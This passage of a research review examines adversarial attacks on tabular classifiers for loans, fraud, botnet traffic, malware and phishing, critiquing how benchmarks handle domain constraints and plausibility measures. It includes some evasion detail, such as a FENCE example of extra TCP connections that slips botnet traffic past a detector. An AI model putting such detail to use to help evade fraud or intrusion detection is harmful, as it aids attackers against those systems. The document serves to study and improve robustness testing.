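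| Row repaired after each step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| Row repaired, some features fixed | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 | 13.0 | 0.501 |

The loan results depend heavily on one rule. For a loan of amount $A$ at monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months,

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332 dollars. An attack that adjusts each of these numbers separately will almost always break the formula that links them. The repair step recalculates the instalment, which leaves about 73% of the successful examples valid.

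Removing invalid rows afterwards therefore made the loan model look almost unharmed, even though an attacker who followed the rules could fool it thousands of times. But the attack that ignored the rules produced the same PR-AUC on loans as the most restricted one, 0.105, so using impossible examples did not distort the estimate of the danger there. It greatly exaggerated the danger for simulated card payments, with a PR-AUC of 0.005 instead of 0.501. This fits the earlier doubts about judging how serious a weakness is by whether the model fails inside the epsilon ball.

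Fixing the features outside the attacker's control cut valid successes on online payments from 93.7 to 4.3, presumably because the network relied on those features. On loans, however, the attack fooled the network about 2,830 times with or without this restriction, and with it every success was valid.

The budget limits even the version with repairs. To repair a one-hot category, Zeng and colleagues set its largest value to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the original category stays at 0.9 or above and every other category at 0.1 or below, so the repair always restores the original. If these columns stay on a 0–1 scale, as the description implies, the benchmark never tests a fraudster who switches to another type of card.

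How the rules were handled also changed which model looked best. The researchers used Square Attack, which needs no gradient, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and a combination of several models. On online payments, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when the attack ignored the rules, but removing invalid rows reversed the order. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a model. The first includes invalid rows, and the second probably reflects ordinary performance, because the neural network's score after the removal was almost the same as with no attack. The researchers did not run Square Attack with the rules built in.

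Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test and say it doesn't model what an attack would cost. They recommend reporting the number of valid successes next to PR-AUC.

### Discounting invalid examples

AURORA, the testing tool that uses a distance threshold to assess plausibility, gives unrealistic examples less weight instead of removing them. Silva and colleagues tried it on an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. The detector used two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state.

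Without any rules, HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it pushed some columns that should contain 0 or 1 as high as 247,739. The distance was about 147 and the threshold about 4, so AURORA reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that converted its results to valid categories changed 42.9% of the predictions, and AURORA did not change that figure.

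AURORA then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The detector scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case against attacks adapted to tables, but 83 and 73 against the original attacks. The less suitable attacks therefore made the same detector look far safer, and Silva and colleagues warn that this could mislead users. Discounting invalid examples has the same drawback as counting them as failures.

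The score is also inconsistent. It subtracts from 100 the average of three percentages: the success rate of attacks that aim for a chosen class, the share of predictions that changed, and the relative loss of accuracy. AURORA discounts only the first two. In the worst case with the original attacks, those two were 0.14% and 0.12%, while the loss of accuracy was 81.07%. Nearly all of the drop from 100 to 73 came from examples that AURORA otherwise dismissed.

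Almost all of the threshold of about 4 comes from allowing 2 for each category, so an attack can change both the protocol and the connection state of every flow without penalty. AURORA doesn't check whether the new protocol can have the new state, and Silva and colleagues leave further rules between features for future work.

### Where the 0.5 comes from

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) applied TabularBench's budget to two newer models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both are existing networks pretrained on synthetic tables. They take a set of labelled rows as context and classify new rows without further training. The researchers attacked them using CAA with a budget of 0.5 and used a budget of 0.3 for the defences.

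On credit scoring, TabPFNv2 had a robust accuracy of 8.5% and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG. Gradually replacing rows in the context with adversarial ones raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to up to 41.2%. A hardened STG reached 81.5%, but this figure calls for caution because Djilani and colleagues reused TabularBench's networks. The closest match there, an STG hardened with synthetic data, flags about 63% of all loans as likely to go unpaid, although only 20% do.

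The study left out malware and botnet traffic, the two tables with the most features, because the two new models can handle at most 500 features. Its results therefore don't cover malware, where a budget of 0.5 is hardest to justify.

In the CAA paper, Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because they considered it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. That is doubtful with a budget of 0.5, which is too small to change a one-hot category on a 0–1 scale. They knew of other ways to measure whether a change would escape notice, but they kept the established norm because, as they pointed out, nobody had checked those measures against human judgement or compared them with one another. This is a fair reason for using L2 provisionally, but it doesn't explain why 0.5 should suit all five tables.

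TabularBench's software can work with other distances. MOEVA and the final check accept any distance function, even one without a gradient. CAPGD is harder to adapt because each new distance needs its own way to project a row back within the budget.

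## Can domain constraints tell a valid row from an impossible one?

A benchmark that counts only valid rows is only as good as its domain constraints, the rules a row must satisfy to be valid. Good constraints can reject a network flow with an impossible byte total, however small the change that produced it. But someone has to write the constraints or extract them from data, and may miss some.

### Kinds of constraint

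Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, define a small language for these rules. A simple rule compares two expressions built from features, constants and ordinary arithmetic, and longer rules join simple ones with "and" or "or". An expression can also refer to a feature's original value, so a rule can forbid an attacker from changing the feature or allow only increases.

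Most of the examples below come from the lists they wrote for loans, botnet traffic and phishing addresses. The one-hot group comes from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), which introduced the botnet attack of that name, and the whole-number rule comes from Ben-Tov and colleagues.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Loans: the attacker can't change the 19 features that the lender controls |
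| One-way feature | Botnet traffic: the attacker can add connections but not remove them |
| Range | Loans: every feature stays between its lowest and highest value in the training data |
| Type | Phishing: the length of an address is a whole number |
| One-hot group | Traffic: exactly one of the columns for connection type is 1 |
| Linear relation | Phishing: the host name is no longer than the whole address |
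| Non-linear relation | Loans: amount, interest rate and term determine the instalment |
| Logical relation | Phishing: an address that contains "http" also contains a slash |

Some of these rules are firmer than others. No address can be shorter than its own host name. But a lender could grant a loan larger than any in the training data, and that loan would count as impossible under the range rule.

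### From a rule to a penalty

Simonetto and colleagues give each rule a penalty for breaking it, as CAPGD does, because a yes-or-no check doesn't show which way to change a row during an attack. The penalty's formula depends on the form of the rule.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b + \tau)$, where $\tau$ is a tiny number |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
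| $a$ is one of several listed values | Distance from $a$ to the nearest listed value |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties |

The loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars and leaves the instalment alone, the loan formula gives 315.54, so the penalty is 332.14 − 315.54 = 16.60. Lowering the instalment by 10 dollars cuts the penalty to 6.60, which indicates that the change brings the row closer to satisfying the formula.

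The penalty for breaking a logical rule can depend on how the rule is written. In this language, "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the count of 'http' is at most 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". For an address with one "http" and no slash, the first half has a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of τ. The rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, so this invalid address gets a penalty of almost zero. Writing "at least 1" instead of "above 0" raises the penalty to 1, although both versions accept the same addresses.

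### Searching with penalties

C-PGD (also written CPGD), the older gradient attack, subtracts the penalties from the loss. MoEvA2, the genetic search, treats the total penalty as a separate objective and starts from copies of the original row, which already satisfies the constraints.

Simonetto and colleagues ran both attacks on neural networks for loans and botnet traffic, with L2 budgets of 0.2 and 4. They also passed PGD's output to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying given equations and conditions. Below, "obeys the rules" means that the attack found a row within the budget that obeys them.

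| Attack | Loans: obeys the rules | Loans: fools the network | Loans: both | Botnet: obeys the rules | Botnet: fools the network | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On botnet traffic, PGD fooled the network every time, but with invalid rows. The solver made every row valid, but none of them then fooled the network. C-PGD also failed. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 rules, each of which adds a term to the gradient that may point in a different direction. MoEvA2 avoids this problem because it uses no gradient, but it needs many generations. Its success rate was 12.92% after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500.

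### Updating related features together

FENCE divides features into families, such as all those that describe traffic on one port, and works as follows.

1. Find the feature with the largest gradient among those the attacker can change.
2. If it belongs to a family, change the family's main feature, which for botnet traffic is the number of packets sent.
3. Adjust the total bytes, the duration, and their minimum and maximum per connection to match.
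4. If the row is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives the wrong answer or the attack runs out of steps.

Chernikova and Oprea report a success rate of 99% at an L2 distance of 16. One of their examples, at a distance of 14, translates directly into traffic. The attacker opens 12 extra TCP connections on port 443, each carrying 87 packets of 1,292 bytes over about 432 seconds. An attacker can rarely get such clear instructions from a list of altered features. But someone has to define the families and their update steps for every new table.

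Chernikova and Oprea say that FENCE guarantees feasible rows, but it enforces only the relations they programmed. In the example, the receiving machine sends nothing back, whereas TCP normally carries data only after the other side has replied. The attacker might be able to produce such traffic with hand-built packets, and one of the ordinary log records printed beside the example shows the same one-sided pattern. So the row is probably realisable, but satisfying FENCE's rules doesn't prove that it is.

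### Repairing the row with a solver

CaFA, the system that contains TabPGD, also uses a solver but leaves it less to repair. TabPGD first finds a row that fools the classifier and has legal types, ranges and categories. An optional second stage reruns the attack, freezing the least useful feature each time, so that fewer features change. The solver then enforces the relations between features. It may alter at most half of the features, and CaFA looks for the smallest number that gives a solution, because every repair risks undoing the attack.

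Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the attacks on a table of phishing pages, using relations that they had extracted automatically from the data.

| Attack | Fools the network | Obeys the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| PGD, then solver | 95.8% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| C-PGD | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 57.0% | 80.2% | 43.5% |
| TabPGD | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
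| TabPGD with fewer features | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| TabPGD with fewer features, then solver | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |

The solver reduced TabPGD's successes by about a fifth but more than tripled the number that were valid. Changing fewer features more than doubled the valid successes before any repair, presumably because it gave the attack fewer chances to break a relation. The comparison with PGD and C-PGD is less informative because both had an L∞ budget of 100, while TabPGD could move a numerical feature by only 1/30 of its range. Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose the settings that gave each attack the most valid successes, but the larger changes probably explain some of the rules that PGD and C-PGD broke.

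### Where the rules come from

Some rules, such as the loan formula, come from experts' general knowledge, and others come from documentation. Simonetto and colleagues used Microsoft's description of the Windows program format to identify 88 malware features that an attacker can't change. They based their relations between malware features on real files and on files that AIMED had modified, so some of these "rules" are patterns with no known exceptions.

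Mining extracts such regularities automatically. Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which begins with every possible rule and deletes those that the data contradict. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no features, A and B. There are four candidate rules:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

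A row with neither feature eliminates the first rule, and a row with both eliminates the last. Together, the two remaining rules require A and B to have the same value. A later row with A but not B eliminates the third rule too. A single malformed row can therefore eliminate a true rule, and a false rule remains if the data lack the combination that would refute it.

Sheatsley and colleagues look only for the most permissive rules, both because the number of candidates grows so fast and because permissive rules describe the least restricted attacker, the worst case for the defender. Even though these rules are permissive, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke them, and enforcing them raised a classifier's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

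The method also has to sort numerical values into a few groups. When Ben-Tov and colleagues reproduced it, they used four groups per feature for one table and six for another. A change that stays within a group can't break any mined rule, which is a drawback when the purpose is to check small changes.

CaFA instead mines denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. Each one lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows. One for loans might be that if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger can't have the smaller instalment. If the other loan is the one of 10,000 dollars, this rule would reject a loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 320 but accept one with an instalment of 340, although the formula gives 348.75. CaFA's denial constraints contain comparisons but no arithmetic, so they can only approximate such a formula. But they tolerate bad data better, because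 CaFA keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violate it.

### Soundness and completeness

A set of rules $T$ can fail in two ways. It is complete if it accepts every real row, and sound if it accepts nothing else:

$$\text{complete: } x \text{ is real} \Rightarrow x \text{ obeys } T, \qquad \text{sound: } x \text{ obeys } T \Rightarrow x \text{ is real}.$$

The words are easy to mix up, because a list with rules missing lacks soundness, not completeness.

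Checking every possible row is infeasible, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimated completeness and soundness on a table of bank customers. They estimated completeness as the share of 1,500 real test rows that obey all the mined rules. To estimate soundness, they altered real rows to break one of four human-written rules and counted how often the mined rules rejected the altered rows.

| Mined rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
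|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The 51,000 rules from Valiant's algorithm accepted about 92% of the deliberately broken rows. The largest set of denial constraints rejected all of them but also rejected 86% of real customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set that best balanced rejecting broken rows with accepting real ones, measured by the harmonic mean of the two rates.

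The soundness figures are debatable because two of the four test rules exclude people who could exist. One requires every student to be single and at most 35, and the other requires everyone with an administrative job to have a secondary education. A married student of 40 is unusual in this table but possible. The 75.1% therefore partly measures how well the mined rules reject rare people, which may be useful for judging plausibility but is weak evidence about validity.

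The choice of rules also changes how dangerous the same attack looks. About 78% of CaFA's attacks on the bank classifier fooled it and obeyed the rules under a poor set of denial constraints, compared with about 30% under a set close to the best balance. The first set probably accepted many impossible rows, while the second may have rejected some possible ones, so the true figure could lie between 30% and 78% or outside that range.

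### What a constraint-satisfaction rate leaves open

The constraint-satisfaction rate is the share of altered rows that obey every listed rule. It does not measure whether an attack works. The solver scored 100% on botnet traffic without fooling the network once, and an attack that returned every row unchanged would also score 100%. The share of rows that both obey the rules and fool the classifier is more useful.

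Even that share doesn't show that anyone could build the object. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by trying to edit 11 real phishing pages according to the attacks' output. One set of edits, for example, lengthened the address from 112 to 113 characters and removed one of its 15 digits. They could carry out none of PGD's sets of edits and 3 of TabPGD's. Changing fewer features raised the number to 6. Adding the mined relations left it at 6, though eleven pages are too few to show that mined relations never help. The mined relations included obvious ones, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the shares of different kinds of link.

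A longer list of rules can also lower the measured success rate without stopping a real attacker. Simonetto and colleagues tested a defence that adds features to the table, each of which is 1 if exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a rule that each added feature must match this definition. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic. In a deployed system, the defender's software would calculate the added features, so every real input would obey the new rule. The classifier trained on the extra features may be harder to fool, but the rule also makes MoEvA2's search harder. Testing an attack that recalculates the added features after each change would show how much of the drop comes from the classifier.

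Sheatsley and colleagues make a good case for rules despite such gaps. They argue that a row that breaks a constraint poses no risk because a vigilant system could discard it. This argument holds if the constraint is true and the system checks it. But with CaFA's chosen rules for the bank, the same check would reject about 12% of genuine customers.

Strict rules can reject genuine rows for trivial reasons too. The loan formula gives 332.1431 dollars, while the lender's records show 332.14, so an untouched loan breaks the equation by about a third of a cent. In a satisfaction rate, this violation counts the same as an instalment of 3 dollars. A tolerance of one cent fixes this case, but someone then has to choose a tolerance for every rule.

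Another response is to measure how badly a row breaks the rules. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, did this for a credit table with six relations. Their score adds up the squared violations,

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{6} c_r(x)^2,$$

where $c_r(x)$ is the amount by which the row breaks rule $r$. Their attack, CARDIFF, alternates steps of PGD with steps of a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy data back into realistic data. Each diffusion step also moves the row in the direction that reduces Φ.

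| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF broke the rules by far the least and still fooled the classifier more often than PGD did. But the violation score is an average of squares, which doesn't show how many rows are valid. Suppose the violations are in dollars. If 99 of 100 loans were perfect and one instalment were off by $126, the average would be about 159, close to CAPGD's score. If all 100 instalments were off by $1.36, every row would be invalid, but the average would be only about 1.85, close to CARDIFF's. Robust accuracy probably counts invalid rows too, since plain PGD would otherwise have had little or no success on this table.

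Dogoulis and colleagues acknowledge that CARDIFF needs rules with a usable gradient, which excludes many logical rules and categories unless someone approximates them with smooth functions. It also works best when the starting row is close to realistic data.

Adding violations together creates the same scale problem as L2 distance, because a one-dollar error counts as much as an error of one percentage point. Reporting the typical violation of each rule in its own units would avoid this. A reader could then see, for example, that an attack gets instalments wrong by a cent or produces addresses with no slash.

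## Can a better distance measure how plausible a changed row looks?

Domain constraints are meant to catch impossible rows, but a possible row can still look implausible. Several researchers have tried to measure plausibility by changing what the distance counts. The new distances correct some of L2's odd rankings, but they rely on statistics of the table or on guesses about what reviewers look at. Their developers seldom compare them with what people notice.

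### Charging more for conspicuous changes

LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues that favours features an expert is less likely to check, multiplies the change to each feature, $r_j$, by a weight $v_j$ before it calculates the distance:

$$\lVert v \odot r \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j (v_j r_j)^2}.$$

Each feature's weight is the absolute value of its correlation with the label. Ballet and colleagues then rescale the weights to form a vector of length 1.

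Suppose salary has a correlation of 0.5 with repayment and the number of pets has a correlation of 0.05, which gives rescaled weights of about 1 and 0.1. Changing the salary by 0.2 of its range gives a weighted distance of 0.2, while changing the number of pets by 0.8 of its range gives only 0.08. Plain L2 would rank the two changes the other way round, at 0.2 and 0.8. But if the pets column runs from 0 to 10, the second change adds eight pets. A loan officer who doesn't normally check this field might still notice that, and a fixed weight can't account for it.

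The attack searches for a change that makes

$$\mathcal{L}(x + r, t) + \lambda \lVert v \odot r \rVert_2$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the label $t$ that the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets the price of a conspicuous change. After each step it returns every feature to the range found in the data. At the end it keeps the row with the smallest weighted distance among those that fooled the classifier.

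On four credit datasets, LowProFool succeeded 86% to 97% of the time, compared with almost 100% for DeepFool. LowProFool's average weighted distance was 20% to 60% lower, but this is weak evidence that its changes are harder to notice, because weighted distance is what it minimises. DeepFool minimises plain distance and did better on that measure.

Ballet and colleagues also compared the size of the changes with the distance from each row to its nearest neighbour. This measure resembles aggressiveness, but the neighbour can belong to either class. The average weighted change was about 6% of that distance on a table of credit-card defaults, but nearly four times that distance on the Australian credit data. An altered Australian application was therefore typically much farther from the original than the nearest real application was.

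Correlation with the label may also be a poor measure of how closely an expert would check a feature. If both the youngest and the oldest applicants often default, age can have a correlation with default close to zero. LowProFool would then barely penalize changes to age, although a date of birth is easy to check. Ballet and colleagues chose correlation partly for its simplicity and accept that other definitions are possible. They also dropped categorical features with no natural order, so their experiments don't cover changes to features such as occupation.

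### Guessing what a fraud investigator checks

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separated the features that people check from those that matter to the model. They multiply each change by

$$\alpha h + \beta\,[(1-h)(1-v) + hv],$$

where $h$ is 1 if an investigator checks the feature and 0 otherwise, $v$ is its importance to the model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings between 0 and 1. With both settings at 0.5, and importance at either 0 or 1, the multipliers are:

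| Feature | Checked by an investigator | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the model | 1 | 0 |
| Unimportant to the model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An attacker can therefore change an unchecked, important feature by any amount without adding to the distance. Changing an unchecked, unimportant feature adds to it, even though nobody would notice, because the researchers wanted to discourage changes that don't help the attack. This may be a good way to guide a search, but it makes the distance a confusing score for plausibility, since the distance combines how conspicuous a change is with how useful it is to the attacker.

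Cartella and colleagues tested the norm on 82 loan applications that a model had correctly rejected. They assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 features. At first, none of the attacks succeeded. The software assumed that the model rejected applications with a risk score above 0.5, but the real cut-off was 0.192, so the attacks stopped too early. Once the researchers corrected the cut-off, all three attacks succeeded every time, and they changed fewer of the checked fields when they used the custom norm.

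| Attack | Checked fields changed, ordinary norm | Checked fields changed, custom norm |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 |

The 64% drop for Boundary is large, but the other two attacks improved by only about 16%. ZOO changed fewer checked fields with the ordinary norm than Boundary did with the custom one, so the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm. A small edit to the credit amount also counts the same as a large one.

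In one case, the ZOO attack got a loan approved by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account. Cartella and colleagues call such examples "highly imperceptible", but that depends on whether anyone checks the changed field, and a bank may be able to look up the account.

They also submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a real fraud-detection system, whose details they kept confidential. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted 6. This is valuable evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory, but it is little evidence about the custom norm, because no investigator checked whether the six accepted transactions looked suspicious.

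### Taking account of correlations

Erdemir and colleagues generalise the epsilon ball by allowing any change $\delta$ for which

$$\lVert \Omega\delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

If the matrix $\Omega$ is diagonal, each feature gets its own weight, and doubling a weight halves the largest change allowed to that feature. One version bases the weights on each feature's correlation with the label, as LowProFool does, but in reverse. It allows larger changes to strongly correlated features because the researchers want the classifier to withstand changes to important features. It would therefore allow larger changes to a salary that LowProFool penalizes heavily for changing. Both choices can suit their purposes, but they can't both measure how plausible a changed salary looks.

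Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together:

$$d_M(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records the spread of each feature and how each pair varies together. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 - 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

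In the German credit data, loan size and duration have a correlation of 0.62. Raising both by one standard deviation gives an L2 distance of 1.41 and a Mahalanobis distance of 1.11. Raising the size and lowering the duration by the same amounts gives the same L2 distance but a Mahalanobis distance of 2.29. Mahalanobis distance is an improvement here because larger loans usually run for longer, which makes the second change less plausible.

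The distance still depends only on the change, not on where the row ends up. For example, an unusual loan might have a size 1.5 standard deviations below average and a duration 1.5 above. An attack that moves both to the average produces an ordinary combination, but the change has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.44, larger than in either of the previous examples.

Erdemir and colleagues prove a link between this distance and how likely an altered row is, assuming the data follow a normal distribution. Their definition uses the altered row, but their proof puts the change made to the row into the formula instead. The two are the same if the original row is exactly average, but not in general.

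They tested the distances by training classifiers on examples made with PGD, keeping the average L2 distance about the same for each method. The Mahalanobis version below uses the covariance of the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless programs. The last four columns show the share of adversarial examples the classifier still detected.

| Task | Average L2 distance in training | No hardening | Equal limits for all features | Correlation weights | Mahalanobis |
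|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 11 | 73% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | – | 92.9% |
| Credit | 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 67.9% |

The advantage varies with the distance. For spam, it disappeared at 0.7, where equal limits gave 89.6% and this Mahalanobis version 89.1%, but returned at 1. The malware results deserve the most weight because the attacks changed real files. For Windows malware, restricting the training changes to the three groups of features that the attacks were known to affect worked better than using correlations between features, as the Mahalanobis version does. The restriction gave 92.9% at a distance of 11 and 95.8% at 25, where the Mahalanobis version reached only 89.0%.

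The credit result is harder to interpret. The adversarial examples came from LowProFool, yet training with the reversed weights still helped slightly, which suggests that the exact weights mattered little. The classifiers were also only 66% to 70% accurate on unaltered applications, about as accurate as approving everyone, since 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks. In all four tasks, the experiment measured which changes are useful for training, so a better score doesn't mean that a reviewer would find the rows more believable.

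### Four measures of the same change

*TabAttackBench* scores attacks on four properties, with lower values meaning that a change is supposedly harder to notice.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Proximity | L2 distance between the original and altered rows |
| Sparsity | Number or share of features changed |
| Deviation | Mahalanobis distance between the two rows, and the share of rows for which it exceeds a threshold |
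| Sensitivity | Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation |

Deviation, like the other three measures, uses only the difference between the original row and the changed one, although it is meant to show whether a row has left the normal range of the data. The benchmark calls a row an outlier if its deviation is above a threshold, which is about 2.45 for two features and a 5% significance level. The unusual loan that an attack made perfectly average has a distance of 3.44, so it would count as an outlier, while an unaltered row always scores zero, however strange it is.

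The benchmark covers 11 tables, 4 types of classifier and 5 attacks. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), BIM (a repeated version of it) and PGD limit the largest change to any feature. DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner search for a small L2 change. The researchers tried limits on the size of the change from 0.01 to 1 and noted where each attack's success rate levelled off. They picked the limit where this happened most often for each attack, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD and 1 for the other two.

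On Adult, a table of personal incomes, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved rows an average L2 distance of at most 0.13, and DeepFool moved them 0.30 to 0.41. The other attacks mostly moved them 0.64 to 1.96, though PGD reached 4.42 against one classifier. Outlier rates on the three tables with categorical data show a similar gap between these two attacks and the others.

| Table | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
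|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Compas | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The pattern has exceptions. On breast-cancer data, even the two L2 attacks produced 67% to 93% outliers, and on phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, BIM produced only 11% against one classifier.

### Is the advantage of L2 attacks circular?

*TabAttackBench* concludes that L2 attacks are better at producing imperceptible examples. For proximity, this is circular because attacks that minimise L2 distance get low L2 distances, as *TabAttackBench* acknowledges when explaining the result.

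The other measures add some information, but they aren't independent of L2 distance. If an attack halves every change to a row, the L2 distance, the Mahalanobis distance and the sensitivity all halve. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for a small change that fools the classifier, while FGSM takes a single step as large as its budget allows. The benchmark therefore compares two ways of choosing the size of a change as well as two norms. A fairer test would give the attacks the same L2 distance and compare the outlier rates, or shrink each successful FGSM or PGD change until it only just fooled the classifier.

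The budgets also seem to differ from the common values. On the phoneme table, which has five features, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 can move a row by at most $0.3\sqrt{5} \approx 0.67$, but the reported distance against one classifier is 1.05. An appendix gives the best budget for that case as 1, which would explain the larger distance. On the breast-cancer data, PGD's distance is 2.11 and BIM's is 0.34. The benchmark attributes this gap to the way PGD searches, but the appendix lists a budget of 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM against that classifier, so much of the gap probably comes from the budgets.

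*TabAttackBench* then combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score using a harmonic mean, a kind of average that small values dominate. Low values are good here, so one very good value can hide poor values on the other measures. This is the opposite of the stated aim, which is that a weakness on any one measure should noticeably affect the score. For example, an attack with values of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores about 0.04, which looks better than the 0.1 of an attack with 0.1 on every measure.

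Failed attacks can also look good, as they do in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of LowProFool. Against logistic regression on the phoneme table, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed no features and had a distance of zero, so it can't have fooled the classifier on any row the classifier had labelled correctly.

Even without these problems, the results would not show that L2 attacks are more realistic. The four measures don't check whether a row obeys the rules of its table, and the benchmark claims only that the changes are harder to perceive.

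### Staying close to real data

A more direct approach is to check whether the altered row resembles real rows, regardless of which row it started from. He et al. do this in their on-manifold attack, where the manifold is the region of feature space in which real data tend to lie. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and then rebuilds the row from it.

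1. Compress the original row into its latent vector $z$.
2. Add a change $\delta$, which starts at zero, and rebuild a full row from $z + \delta$.
3. Adjust $\delta$ to push the classifier towards a wrong answer while keeping $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ small.
4. Repeat until $\delta$ hardly changes, and return the rebuilt row.

The attack still uses L2 distance, measured between latent vectors instead of rows. A small step in latent space can change several related features together. The network also outputs a single category for each categorical feature, which avoids rows that are 30% one category and 70% another.

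He and colleagues propose the in-distribution success rate to measure how many adversarial examples remain statistically indistinguishable from the input data. Across six datasets and three types of classifier, they report that their autoencoder-based attack produces substantially fewer outliers than FGSM, PGD and image-based attacks that also use autoencoders. The measure naturally favors attacks that build rows with a model of the data. The researchers acknowledge that their attack depends on how well the autoencoder rebuilds rows. If it rebuilds them poorly, a row can change even when $\delta$ is zero, possibly in features the attacker can't alter, such as the applicant's age.

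### Typical rows that break rules

A row can look typical and still be impossible. If a network reconstructs the earlier 10,000-dollar loan with an instalment of 330 dollars instead of 332.14, every value is ordinary and the row is very close to a real one, but the loan formula no longer holds. He and colleagues use a training objective that rewards accurate reconstruction but has no term for such rules. Dogoulis and colleagues had to add a term for them to their diffusion attack.

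The Mahalanobis distance has trouble with exact rules. If total debt always equals mortgage debt plus card debt, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula above can't be used as it stands. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, leaves out the part of a change that breaks the rule. Raising only the total by 3,000 dollars then gets the same score as raising each debt by 1,000 and the total by 2,000, although only the second change is possible. Adding a small number to the diagonal of the matrix instead gives the impossible change a very large distance, so whether an impossible row looks close or distant can depend on which fix the software uses. One-hot columns cause the same problem because they always add up to 1.

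### What could anchor the score?

If the reviewer is a program, a researcher can test plausibility directly by running that program on the altered rows. The researcher also needs to run it on genuine rows for comparison, because a program that flags 30% of altered rows is not much use if it also flags 25% of genuine ones.

Human reviewers are harder to replace with a formula. Ballet and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues, Erdemir and colleagues and *TabAttackBench* report no experiment in which people judged altered rows. Simonetto and colleagues noted the lack of such experiments. Without them, there is no good basis for saying that a weighted distance of 0.08 is inconspicuous, or that halving it makes an application twice as hard to catch.

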